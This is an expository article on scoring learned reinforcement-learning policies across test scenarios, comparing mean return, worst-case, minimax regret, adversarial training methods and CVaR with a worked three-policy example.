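# Worst-case and CVaR scoring of learned policies across scenarios

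## Policies, scenarios and the table of returns

Worst-case scoring and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) scoring grade a learned policy by its bad outcomes. A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, uses to choose its actions. A learned policy comes from a training algorithm instead of being written by an engineer, and it is often a neural network. Researchers test a policy under many conditions and must combine the results into one number before they can rank policies, select one or train a better one. They usually use the mean. The worst-case score is the lowest result, and CVaR is the average over the worst fraction of results. These scores can rank the same policies differently, so the choice of score partly determines which policy ranks first.

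### A hopping robot

A standard test case is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, used a version with four body parts and three joints. At every time step the policy reads the positions and velocities of the joints and sets a torque at each one. The robot then earns a reward: its forward speed, minus a small charge for effort, plus a bonus of 1 for staying up. One attempt is an episode. It lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the torso sinks too low or tips too far. The total reward over the episode is the return, and a return above 2,500 roughly corresponds to a hopper that keeps moving forward without falling until time runs out. (Many training algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Rajeswaran and colleagues report their test returns without one.)

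A rollout is one episode run with a fixed policy. A scenario is one fixed setting of the test conditions, for example a torso mass of 6 and a ground friction of 2.0. The hopper's policy must act without observing either value directly.

Two rollouts of the same policy in the same scenario can have different returns, because the starting position varies and the policy may add random noise to its torques. The scenario score J(π, s) is the expected return of policy π in scenario s over this randomness. Testers estimate it by averaging the returns of several rollouts.

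### The table and the rule that collapses it

Testing several policies in several scenarios produces a table with a row for each policy, a column for each scenario and a few rollouts in each cell. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses this layout for agents and tasks of any kind, with accuracy or total reward as the entries. The layout also fits software agents built on language models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and record a 1 or a 0 for each run, so each cell holds a success rate.

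The scenario grid is the set of columns together with a weight for each column. A score is then a rule that turns a row into one number. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, who study choices such as how to secure a city's water supply, split every such rule into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to keep the raw results or convert them, for example into passes and fails. Next comes the choice of which scenarios to count, and last the arithmetic that combines them. Mean-return scoring keeps the raw scenario scores, counts every scenario and takes the weighted average:

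M(π) = w₁J(π, s₁) + w₂J(π, s₂) + … + wₙJ(π, sₙ), where the weights add up to 1.

If one policy does at least as well as another in every scenario, the mean, the worst case and CVaR will all rank it at least as high. The choice of rule matters when each policy does better than the other in at least one scenario.

### Where the grid comes from

Scenarios can come from a regular sweep of parameters. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust control, lays an even mesh over the parameters of each simulated robot and runs several episodes at every point. Its hardest hopper test varies ground friction from 0.1 to 3.0, torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0. Even a regular sweep depends heavily on its ranges. The hopper's standard torso mass is 3.53, so every hopper on this mesh has a lighter torso than the standard one. Sweeps also grow quickly,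 since ten values for each of three parameters already make 1,000 scenarios.

Testers can also draw scenarios at random. For training, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew torso mass from a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. About seven in ten draws fall between 4.5 and 7.5, compared with half the points in an even sweep from 3 to 9. A plain average over such draws therefore gives more weight to robots of middling mass, even though every draw counts the same. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) draw 10,000 random levels (maps that an agent must cross, for instance) and run ten episodes on each. They keep only levels that an agent can solve, a choice that also affects what the test measures.

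*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses eight hand-picked hopper tests, named A to H, which give some surfaces a friction of 1.3 and the others 0.7. In test A, the torso and leg have the high value, and the floor, thigh and foot have the low one. The eight tests are a selection from the 32 possible combinations of five surfaces with two settings each. Rutherford and colleagues object that hand-designed levels are arbitrary and that results on them do not represent performance in general. They also grant that such levels show how an agent handles tasks people care about. That seems an advantage when a designer knows of a dangerous case that random draws would rarely produce.

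Weighting all tasks equally is a fairly strong choice. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that two hundred tasks may look different but exercise the same skill, in which case a plain average counts that skill two hundred times. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, give the example of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users submit prompts and language models compete to answer them. The weights there depend on who submits prompts, and a user could raise a model's score by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

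Averaging in stages also changes the weights, though less visibly. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) test 20 algorithms across 220 altered conditions, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. They put each task on a common scale, then average over the conditions that alter one factor (such as gravity), then over the factors in a task, then over tasks. For algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator, the hopper task has 24 conditions, with gravity, body shape and motor gearing each ranging from 0.6 to 1.4 times normal. A task in which a robot arm reaches for a target has only eight, so each reaching condition counts three times as much as each hopper condition. This weighting is defensible because it stops the task with the most conditions from dominating, but readers are unlikely to infer it from the final score.

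Balduzzi and colleagues propose computing the weights from the table with a method that ignores duplicate tasks. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises the good objection that testers then can't mark a task as important by repeating it, and that the method may end up judging agents on just a few tasks. No formula settles which scenarios matter, because that depends on where the policy will be used, which someone has to know or decide.

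### Three policies, ten scenarios

An invented example illustrates the trade-offs. Three policies are tested on the same ten scenarios, each with weight one tenth, and each policy's score in each scenario is known exactly.

| Policy | Scenario scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 in nine scenarios, 0 in one | 90 |
| B | 80 in all ten | 80 |
| C | 95 in eight scenarios, 45 in two | 85 |

Mean-return scoring ranks A first, C second and B last. A beats B in nine scenarios and loses badly in one.

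The mean of each row depends only on the row's total, not on how that total is spread across scenarios. Any policy whose ten scores add up to 900 would tie with A, including one that scored 90 everywhere. Ten extra points in a scenario that already goes well cancel ten points lost in a scenario that goes badly, whatever those points represent.

This is a serious loss of information for agents that act on real systems. Rabanser and colleagues note that mean task success, the dominant score for AI agents, does not distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a formatting error from the deletion of files. They leave safety out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well.

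The ranking also depends on the weights. Suppose A's zero comes from a slippery floor, and the tester happens to include three slippery floors instead of one. A's mean falls to 900/12 = 75, below B's. A has the higher mean only while the slippery floor carries less than 20% of the weight.

### When the mean is the right score

The case for the mean is strongest when a policy is used many times independently and the results add up. Suppose an operator runs A 100 times, each time on a scenario drawn at random from the ten. A single use has a 10% chance of scoring 0, but the average over 100 uses has a standard deviation of only 3 points around 90. The chance that A's total falls below B's certain 8,000 is less than one in a thousand. An operator who cares about the total should take A, since B would score about 1,000 points less on average.

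This argument depends largely on the runs being independent. If each robot goes to one building and stays there, a robot on a slippery floor scores 0 a hundred times in a row. The manufacturer, who sells thousands of robots, still sees an average near 90, while the customer with that robot sees only failures. Whether the mean is fair to use depends on who bears the losses and whether good results elsewhere can make up for them.

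Later uses often cannot make up for a low score. If a score of 0 means that the robot breaks, there are no later uses, and the robot has only a 35% chance of getting through ten uses intact under policy A. A policy that will run only once or a few times has a milder version of this problem, because its average score over those runs may be far from its long-run average. McPhail and colleagues recommend more risk-averse rules as the consequences of failure become more severe. In their example, a planner choosing a city's water supply would use the extreme scenarios, since running dry is a disaster, while a planner restoring a stream on a fixed budget could reasonably consider a wider or milder range.

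The mean also needs trustworthy weights, such as measured frequencies of floor types in the buildings where the robots will work. Without such numbers, equal weights rest on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely when there is no evidence that one is likelier than another. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much relying on this principle can affect the choice of policy. It scores 100 climate policies in 100 possible worlds, each combining different published assumptions about the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. Limiting the largest shortfall from the best choice in each world selects a policy that reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. The policy with the highest equally weighted average gets there nearly thirty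 years later. Rennels and colleagues point out that the principle assumes there is no reason to favour any of the models, which is not always true of climate-economy models.

### How training builds in the mean

Scores are used in training as well as in the final test, because a training algorithm works by maximising a score. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by acting and collecting rewards, the standard score is the expected return. The policy-gradient methods that Rajeswaran and colleagues build on run the current policy for a batch of episodes (240 at a time in their experiments), adjust the network to make the actions in high-return episodes more likely, and repeat with the updated policy. If all the episodes come from one scenario, the policy gets no reward for coping with any other.

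Domain randomisation is the simplest remedy. The trainer draws scenarios at random from a chosen distribution, for instance a new torso mass and friction for each episode, and maximises the average return. The training objective is then M(π) again, weighted by the sampling distribution. Zouitine and colleagues stress that the method does not optimise worst-case performance, though practitioners have used it convincingly in applications. A policy like A, which gives up return in one scenario to score highly in the rest, can be optimal under domain randomisation.

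Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate policies, gives each one a score called its fitness, and produces the next generation by varying or recombining the best. A widely used version, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the policy's parameters and repeatedly shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that scored well. Rajeswaran and colleagues cite a walking controller from 2010 that CMA-ES tuned for average performance over an ensemble of simulated models. Because the search uses only each candidate's score, a designer can replace the mean with another scoring rule without changing the rest of the algorithm, whereas in a policy-gradient method the update itself has to change.

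## The worst case and worst-case regret

The worst-case score of a policy is its lowest scenario score on the grid:

W(π) = min{J(π, s₁), J(π, s₂), …, J(π, sₙ)}

In the worst case, policy A scores 0, B scores 80 and C scores 45. The ranking is B, C, A, the reverse of the ranking by mean. Only the lowest score in each row counts. A policy that scored 0 in all ten scenarios would tie with A, and A would stay last even if its other nine scores rose to 1,000.

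The worst-case score also does not depend on the weights on the grid. A policy's mean is lowest when all the weight is on its worst scenario, so its lowest possible mean equals W(π). The worst-case score is therefore a mean under the least favourable weights, which can differ from policy to policy.

### The argument for the minimum

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the rule of maximising the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald. The argument for the rule assumes that the tester does not know the weights, that any scenario on the grid may occur, and that the tester wants a guarantee. The minimum is then the natural score, because it is the largest return the tester can promise whichever scenario occurs.

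People rarely know nothing about the weights. Someone who has visited a few of the buildings may be confident that slippery floors are rarer than 20%, the point at which B's mean overtakes A's, without knowing the exact figure. The worst-case score doesn't use that knowledge, but capping the weight that any one scenario can receive does, and this leads to CVaR.

The assumption that any scenario may occur fits best when an attacker picks the scenario to make the policy fail. An attacker who knows about A's weakness will choose the slippery floor every time, however rare such floors are. Without an attacker, the tester still has to make a rough yes-or-no judgement about whether each scenario is likely enough to go on the grid.

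W(π) guarantees only the average return within each scenario, so a score of 80 could mean 100 in four fifths of the rollouts and 0 in the rest. It guarantees nothing about scenarios outside the grid. Choosing B over A also lowers the return by 20 points in nine scenarios out of ten. The guarantee seems worth that loss if a score of 0 means a broken robot, but not if it means a late delivery.

### Robust Markov decision processes

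The formal version of this idea starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities P are unknown but belong to a permitted set U. The designer looks for the policy that solves

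max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under P. Theorists describe this as a game in which the policy maximises and an imaginary adversary, often called Nature, picks the dynamics.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the idea to 1973 and the active field to the mid-2000s. Two standard references appeared in 2005: Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and a paper by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui on uncertain transition matrices. Nilim and El Ghaoui solved problems with finitely many steps by minimax dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and assumes the worst permitted transitions at each one. A scenario grid is the simple case in which U has finitely many members, such as one set of dynamics for each torso mass of the hopper.

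In practice, U often comes from data. An engineer records transitions, estimates P from them and includes in U every transition model within some margin of the estimate. The margin is narrower where there are more observations. Grand-Clément notes that if this procedure produces a set containing the true dynamics 95% of the time, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case return over U at least 95% of the time, with no guarantee in the remaining cases.

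The answer therefore depends on the choice of U. If U is too small, it may leave out the real robot's dynamics, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to that robot. If U is too large, the policy gives up return to prepare for dynamics that no real robot has. In the three-policy example, removing the slippery floor from the grid changes the worst-case scores to 100 for A, 80 for B and 45 for C, which moves A from last place to first.

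The shape of the set also matters. Grand-Clément shows that for a general set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large problem. Theorists usually avoid this by assuming rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the transitions out of each state independently. The adversary's problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve.

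However, the rectangularity assumption can make the adversary unrealistically strong. A real hopper's torso mass stays the same for the whole episode, but a rectangular adversary could make the torso heavy at take-off and light on landing. A finite grid has neither problem, since the tester can measure the policy's score in each scenario and take the lowest.

When the scenario stays fixed, an agent can also score better by working out which scenario it is in. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent does not know which is which. Without memory, the best worst-case policy is to choose at random every time. With memory, the agent can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory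 and 4.3 with it, out of a possible 4.7.

### A scenario that no policy can solve

The main objection to the worst-case score is that a single scenario can hide the differences between policies. If we add an eleventh scenario to the table, a floor with no friction, where every possible policy scores 0, then A, B and C all have a worst-case score of 0, even though B still copes with the slippery floor and A still does not.

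Deleting the impossible scenario works if someone knows it is impossible, but that is hard to know when an automatic sweep produces a grid of thousands of scenarios. Deletion also doesn't help with scenarios that are nearly impossible. If the best attainable return on some floor is 3, no policy can have a worst-case score above 3, and small differences on that floor may decide the whole ranking of policies.

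The problem gets worse in training, because an adversary looks for such scenarios, and a policy that earns nothing whatever it does has no signal to learn from. Dennis and colleagues trained an adversary to build mazes that minimized an agent's reward, and it learned to put the goal where the agent could not reach it. They also let an adversary apply extra torques to the hopper's joints, raising the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 training iterations. After that the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

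### Regret

The usual reply is to score a policy against what was possible. Its regret in a scenario is

Regret(π, s) = J*(s) − J(π, s),

where J*(s) is the best expected return that any policy can get in scenario s. On the frictionless floor J* is 0, so every policy has zero regret there and the scenario drops out of the comparison. Minimax regret, a rule that Dennis and colleagues credit to Leonard Savage, chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the best attainable return is 100 in each of the ten original scenarios, the three policies compare as follows.

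| Policy | Worst case, ten scenarios | Worst case, eleven scenarios | Largest regret, eleven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 45 | 0 | 55 |

Ranking by worst-case regret restores the order B, C, A. Worst-case regret and worst-case return can also rank policies differently when every scenario is solvable. Suppose the best attainable return is 30 on ice and 100 on carpet. One policy scores 30 on ice and 40 on carpet, and another scores 25 and 95. The first has the better worst-case return, 30 compared with 25, but its largest regret is 60, compared with 5 for the second. Most operators would probably choose the second.

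Taking the maximum of regret over scenarios is essential, because averaging regret with fixed weights ranks policies the same way as mean return. The weighted average of regret equals the weighted average of J* minus the mean return M(π), and the weighted average of J* is the same for every policy.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds in every scenario where success is possible, minimax regret will choose a policy that does so, provided the gap between the rewards for success and failure is wider than the spread within either group. This condition holds, for example, when successes earn between 80 and 100 and failures between 0 and 10. The worst-case score does not guarantee this choice, because one unsolvable scenario can give such a policy the same score as a useless one.

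Regret works well when someone can compute the optimum for each scenario. Rennels and colleagues could do this for their climate policies because they built each candidate as the best policy for one of the possible worlds. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. Minimax regret therefore favours fast emissions cuts.

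### Estimating regret with two agents

For most learned policies nobody knows J*. Dennis and colleagues replace it with the return of a second agent, in an algorithm called PAIRED. It trains three learners together: an adversary that builds scenarios, a protagonist (the agent the designer wants to use) and an antagonist (the second agent). In their maze task, each round goes like this:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
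2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the maze.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, the protagonist receives its negative, and all three update.

The adversary earns nothing from an impossible maze, because both agents score 0. It earns the most from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Faster solutions earn more reward, so the antagonist scores higher in simple mazes, and the adversary's best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot solve. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

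The tests used hand-designed mazes that the agents had not seen, with ten trials for each of five training runs. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, agents trained with a worst-case adversary in 10%, and agents trained with domain randomisation in none. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. These rates are modest, but they show that the choice of training score can determine whether an agent learns to navigate at all.

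The accuracy of the two-agent estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both agents fail in a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0, just as it is in an impossible maze. Rutherford and colleagues point out that exact regret can be computed only in the simplest tasks, and they find that common practical estimates track the agent's success rate rather than its regret.

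*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows how PAIRED can fail. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind early and never recovered. The adversary could then keep regret high with very simple tracks that the antagonist could drive well and the protagonist could not. After five million training steps, the protagonist still failed on plain round tracks. Part of the difficulty is that the adversary is itself hard to train. In the maze task, it must set more than 169 parameters before it receives any reward. Mediratta and colleagues got much better results by rewarding the learners for varied choices and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist.

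### High regret with nothing to learn

Even exact regret has a weakness, because it can be high when no single policy could lower it in every scenario. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The agent must turn left or right without seeing which side the goal is on, and it earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. An agent that knew the answer would earn 1, while guessing earns 0 on average, so the regret of guessing is 1. No single policy can have a regret below 1 in both mazes.

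Suppose the scenarios also include ordinary mazes, which the agent can learn to solve and which give a reward of at most 0.9. Regret in these mazes cannot exceed 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing the T-mazes. The agent has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes, and it rarely practises on the ordinary ones.

The same thing happens when testers score policies by minimax regret. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none of them. The T-mazes have the same effect as the frictionless floor, although they are impossible to guess reliably rather than impossible to solve.

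Beukman and colleagues confirmed the effect in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The agent could see the answer in one version but not in the other, and the stakes were ten times higher when the answer was hidden. A standard regret-based method trained almost entirely on the hidden version. Its agent found the right lever there about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible rate, but it also failed when the answer was visible. In a hopper task with a similar problem, regret-based training reached a return of 67, worst-case training reached 86, and a method designed to avoid the problem reached 193.

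That method, ReMiDi, first finds a minimax-regret policy. It then fixes the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret scenarios and repeats the process on the remaining scenarios. This requires knowing which situations each scenario can produce, which is often impractical. Beukman and colleagues built their tests to contain irreducible regret, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Irreducible regret seems more likely to matter for agents that cannot see important facts about their surroundings.

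### Training against an adversary

Optimising the worst case directly would require testing the policy on the whole grid after every update. Adversarial training replaces these tests with a second learner, trained alongside the policy to find difficult conditions.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic version of adversarial training for simulated robots. On the hopper, the protagonist controls the joints and the adversary pushes on the foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. The algorithm trains the protagonist for some updates while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then trains the adversary while the protagonist's policy stays fixed, and repeats this for 500 iterations. The adversary applies forces because many simulator errors, such as a wrong friction value, affect the robot much as an extra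 push would.

The limit on the adversary's force serves as the permitted set. With a limit of zero, this is ordinary training, and with a very high limit the adversary can always stop the robot. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and tested them with masses and frictions not used in training. The adversarially trained policies generally kept higher returns than the ordinary ones. In undisturbed conditions, the best adversarially trained hopper scored slightly lower than the best ordinary one (3,590 versus 3,614), while the best adversarially trained two-legged walker scored higher (5,854 versus 5,418).

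Training two opponents together is often unstable because every update to one changes the problem facing the other. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a common failure in which the adversary learns faster than the protagonist and its pushes become too aggressive for the protagonist to learn from. PAIRED's theory has a related gap. Its minimax-regret result holds if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no learner can gain by changing only its own policy, but nothing ensures that training reaches one.

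#### An adversary with a convergence guarantee

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, obtain a guarantee by making the adversary much simpler. Instead of a neural network that builds scenarios, their adversary is a list of probabilities, one for each scenario in a fixed set. Each round of the algorithm, called NCC, has four steps:

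1. Draw a batch of training scenarios using the current probabilities.
2. Run the policy in every scenario in the set and give each one a score, which can be the policy's regret or its negative return.
3. Improve the policy on the training batch with a small step.
4. Move probability towards the high-scoring scenarios with a much larger step, and adjust the list so that it still adds up to 1.

With probabilities y₁ to yₙ and scores s₁ to sₙ, the adversary maximises

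y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + yₙsₙ + τH(y).

The entropy H(y) is larger when the probabilities are more even, and the temperature τ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the best choice would be to put all the probability on the worst scenario. With it, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), apart from a small minimum that the proof requires for each scenario. On the original ten scenarios, policy A has a regret of 100 in one and 0 in the other nine. The bad scenario receives 94% of the probability at τ = 20, but only 23% at τ = 100. The algorithm therefore optimises a softened worst case, and the trainer controls the amount of softening by choosing τ.

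The entropy term also gives the adversary exactly one best response to each policy, and a fast-moving adversary can stay close to that response while the policy changes slowly. Monette and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm will visit a policy that small changes can barely improve, even against the adversary's best response. This policy may not be the last one, and because the guarantee is local, a very different policy might do better. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a policy that gives every action at least some minimum probability.

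Monette and colleagues tested a version of the method that departs from the proof in several ways, because the exact version performed worse. For example, the tested version usually swaps low-scoring scenarios for new ones during training. Over ten training runs per method, it beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. In mazes where the exact regret was available, training on regret gave the most robust policies on the hardest solvable levels. On XLand-Minigrid, a more difficult set of tasks, the method clearly improved results only when it used a different score, which favours scenarios the agent solves about half the time. The guarantee does not cover that score, so the guarantee cannot explain the largest improvement.

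#### Steadier value estimates

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, keep the alternating contest and a neural-network adversary but change how both sides estimate value. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return following an action, and use its predictions to improve the policy. Against a changing opponent, a single critic can be badly wrong. UACER gives each side several critics, with different starting weights and activation functions, and combines their predictions as

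estimate = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions.

The coefficient β starts at about 1 and decays towards zero. Early in training, actions on which the critics disagree get a bonus, which encourages exploration. Later the estimate is close to a plain average. The accompanying theorem is about these estimates and assumes that each critic is right on average. It does not show that the two policies converge.

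The experiments covered four simulated control tasks, with five training runs of 200 alternating iterations each. Wu and colleagues then froze every protagonist and trained a new adversary specifically to beat it. The average returns against that adversary were:

| Task | UACER | Best earlier adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 335 | 111 |
| Walker | 342 | 258 |
| Hopper | 97 | 15 |
| Cheetah | 313 | 293 |

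The hopper result is a large improvement, but the cheetah result is within the margin of error. Training was also steadier on most tasks. On the cart-pole, the average drop in performance between consecutive checks was 17%, compared with 36% for the next best method. But on the cheetah it was 7.7%, a larger drop than four of the five other methods had.

Training a new adversary against a frozen policy is a much harder test than replaying the adversary from training, which the policy has already learned to resist. The result is still only an upper bound on the true worst-case score, since a better adversary might find a scenario where the policy scores lower. A high return in this test can therefore come from a robust policy or a weak adversary.

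## Conditional value-at-risk: averaging the worst fraction

CVaR lies between the mean and the worst-case score. The tester chooses α, which sets how much of the grid counts. At α = 0.2, CVaR is the average score over the worst fifth of the grid by weight.

### Computing the score

Let X be the scenario score that a policy gets when the tester draws a scenario at random with the grid's weights. The quantile of X at level α, known in finance as the value-at-risk, is the smallest score q for which P(X ≤ q) is at least α. It marks the edge of the worst α fraction, and CVaR is the average of the outcomes up to that edge. On a grid the calculation goes like this:

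1. Sort the scenarios from the lowest score to the highest.
2. Add up their weights from the bottom until the total reaches α. The score of the last scenario added is the quantile q.
3. If the last scenario takes the total past α, keep only the part of its weight that brings the total to exactly α.
4. Multiply each score by the weight kept, add up the results and divide by α.

For policy C at α = 0.25, the two scenarios at 45 have a total weight of 0.2, and the remaining 0.05 is half the weight of one scenario at 95. The CVaR is (0.2 × 45 + 0.05 × 95)/0.25 = 55.

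Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a formula that does the same for any distribution with a finite mean:

CVaR_α(X) = { E[X · 1(X ≤ q)] − q · (P(X ≤ q) − α) } / α

Here 1(X ≤ q) equals 1 when X is at or below q and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term removes the surplus weight at X = q. CVaR is also the average of the quantiles at all levels between 0 and α.

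Many papers define CVaR more simply, as the plain average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. The two definitions agree when X varies smoothly, but a grid has only a few possible scores, and there the plain average can be far from the correct CVaR. At α = 0.15, policy A's quantile is 100, because its single zero covers only 0.1 of the weight. Every one of A's outcomes is at or below 100, so the plain average is 90, the overall mean, while the correct CVaR is 33. If A then improves from 100 to 101 in eight of its nine good scenarios, the plain average falls from 90 to 50, because only the zero and the one remaining score of 100 are at or below the quantile.

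The names and levels attached to CVaR vary between sources. Finance often uses "expected shortfall" for CVaR with the sign reversed, so that a larger number means more risk. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) uses "CVaR" for the plain average and "expected shortfall" for the correct version. A CVaR "at 95%" usually means α = 0.05.

### The three policies as curves

A policy's CVaR is a curve in α. It starts at the minimum, never falls as α grows and ends at the mean. The curves for the three policies have simple formulas:

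- A is 0 up to α = 0.1, then 100 − 10/α.
- B is always 80.
- C is 45 up to α = 0.2, then 95 − 10/α.

The 10 in A's formula is the weight of its bad scenario (0.1) times that scenario's shortfall from the others (100 points). C's bad scenarios have twice the total weight but half the shortfall, which also gives 10.

| α | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 80 | 45 | B, C, A |
| 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 45 | B, A, C |
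| 0.4 | 75 | 80 | 70 | B, A, C |
| 0.6 | 83 | 80 | 78 | A, B, C |
| 0.8 | 88 | 80 | 83 | A, C, B |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | A, C, B |

A overtakes C at about α = 0.18 and B at 0.5, and C overtakes B at two thirds. Four of the six possible rankings of the three policies therefore occur as α varies. A claim that A beats B "by CVaR" is of little use unless the tester also reports the level α.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

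The definition above requires finding the quantile before averaging. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does both at once. They wrote it for financial losses. For rewards it becomes

CVaR_α(X) = max over y of { y − E[(y − X)₊]/α },

where (y − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls short of y, or zero if it does not. The number y acts as a target. Raising the target increases the first term, but it also increases the average shortfall, which the formula charges at a rate of 1/α.

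The best target y is the quantile. Raising y by one small unit adds one unit to the first term. It also adds one unit to the shortfall in every outcome below y, so the penalty grows by P(X < y)/α. The total therefore rises with y while the probability of falling below y is less than α, and falls once that probability exceeds α, which puts the maximum at the edge of the worst α fraction. There, the average shortfall divided by α equals the gap between the quantile and the tail average, so subtracting it from the quantile gives the tail average.

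For C at α = 0.25, a target of 90 gives 90 − (0.2 × 45)/0.25 = 54, a target of 95 gives 95 − 40 = 55, and a target of 100 gives 40. The maximum is 55, as before. At α = 0.2, every target from 45 to 95 gives 45. The quantile is ambiguous because exactly a fifth of the weight is below any score in that range, but the CVaR is still 45.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper assumed that no single outcome has a positive probability, which rules out scenario grids. Their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions built from scenarios and finite samples. Acerbi and Tasche also proved that the formula agrees with the definition that splits the boundary scenario.

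The formula is most useful for choosing a policy, because the designer can maximise over the policy and the target y together. For a portfolio of investments, the return is a linear function of the amounts invested, so on a finite set of scenarios the problem reduces to linear programming, and any local optimum is the best possible. A neural network's return does not depend so simply on its parameters, so the formula still applies but no longer guarantees that a search will find the best policy. When X is the return of an episode, the formula does simplify the search, because once y is fixed the designer only has to maximise an ordinary expected value (Luo and Delage, 2026, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*).

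### CVaR as a mean with capped weights

Like the worst-case score, CVaR is a mean under the least favourable weights, but with a limit on how far the weights can move:

CVaR_α(X) = min over v of { v₁J(π, s₁) + … + vₙJ(π, sₙ) },

where the new weights v₁ to vₙ add up to 1 and no vᵢ exceeds wᵢ/α. In other words, an adversary may multiply the weight of any scenario by at most 1/α.

This equals CVaR because the adversary minimizes the mean by giving the lowest-scoring scenario as much weight as the cap allows, then the next lowest, and so on until the weights total 1. Under the cap, the worst scenarios with a total original weight of α can hold a weight of α × 1/α = 1. The adversary therefore places all its weight on the worst α fraction, and a scenario that straddles the edge of that fraction receives the remaining weight. The result is the average computed in the four steps above.

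With ten equally weighted scenarios and α = 0.2, the cap on each scenario's weight is one half. For A, the adversary puts half the weight on the scenario scoring zero and must put the other half on one scoring 100, which gives 50. For C, it puts half on each of the two scenarios scoring 45, which gives 45. At α = 1, the cap equals the original weight, so the weights can't change and the result is the mean. At α = 0.1 or below, a single scenario can take all the weight, so the result is the minimum.

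This second reading gives α a concrete meaning. If no scenario is more than k times as frequent in real use as on the grid, the policy's mean return in real use is at least its CVaR at level 1/k. A's mean equals B's when 20% of floors are slippery, which is twice their weight on the grid, so A's CVaR equals B's at α = ½.

#### Errors in the dynamics

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) applies the same idea to errors in a model of the world. Here X is the return of a whole episode, and the adversary changes the transition probabilities instead of the scenario weights. It may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, as long as the probabilities out of every state still add up to 1 and the product of the factors along any possible episode is at most a budget η. Stated in terms of rewards, the result is that the lowest expected return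 the adversary can cause equals the CVaR at level 1/η. A policy with a high CVaR is therefore also robust to some modelling error.

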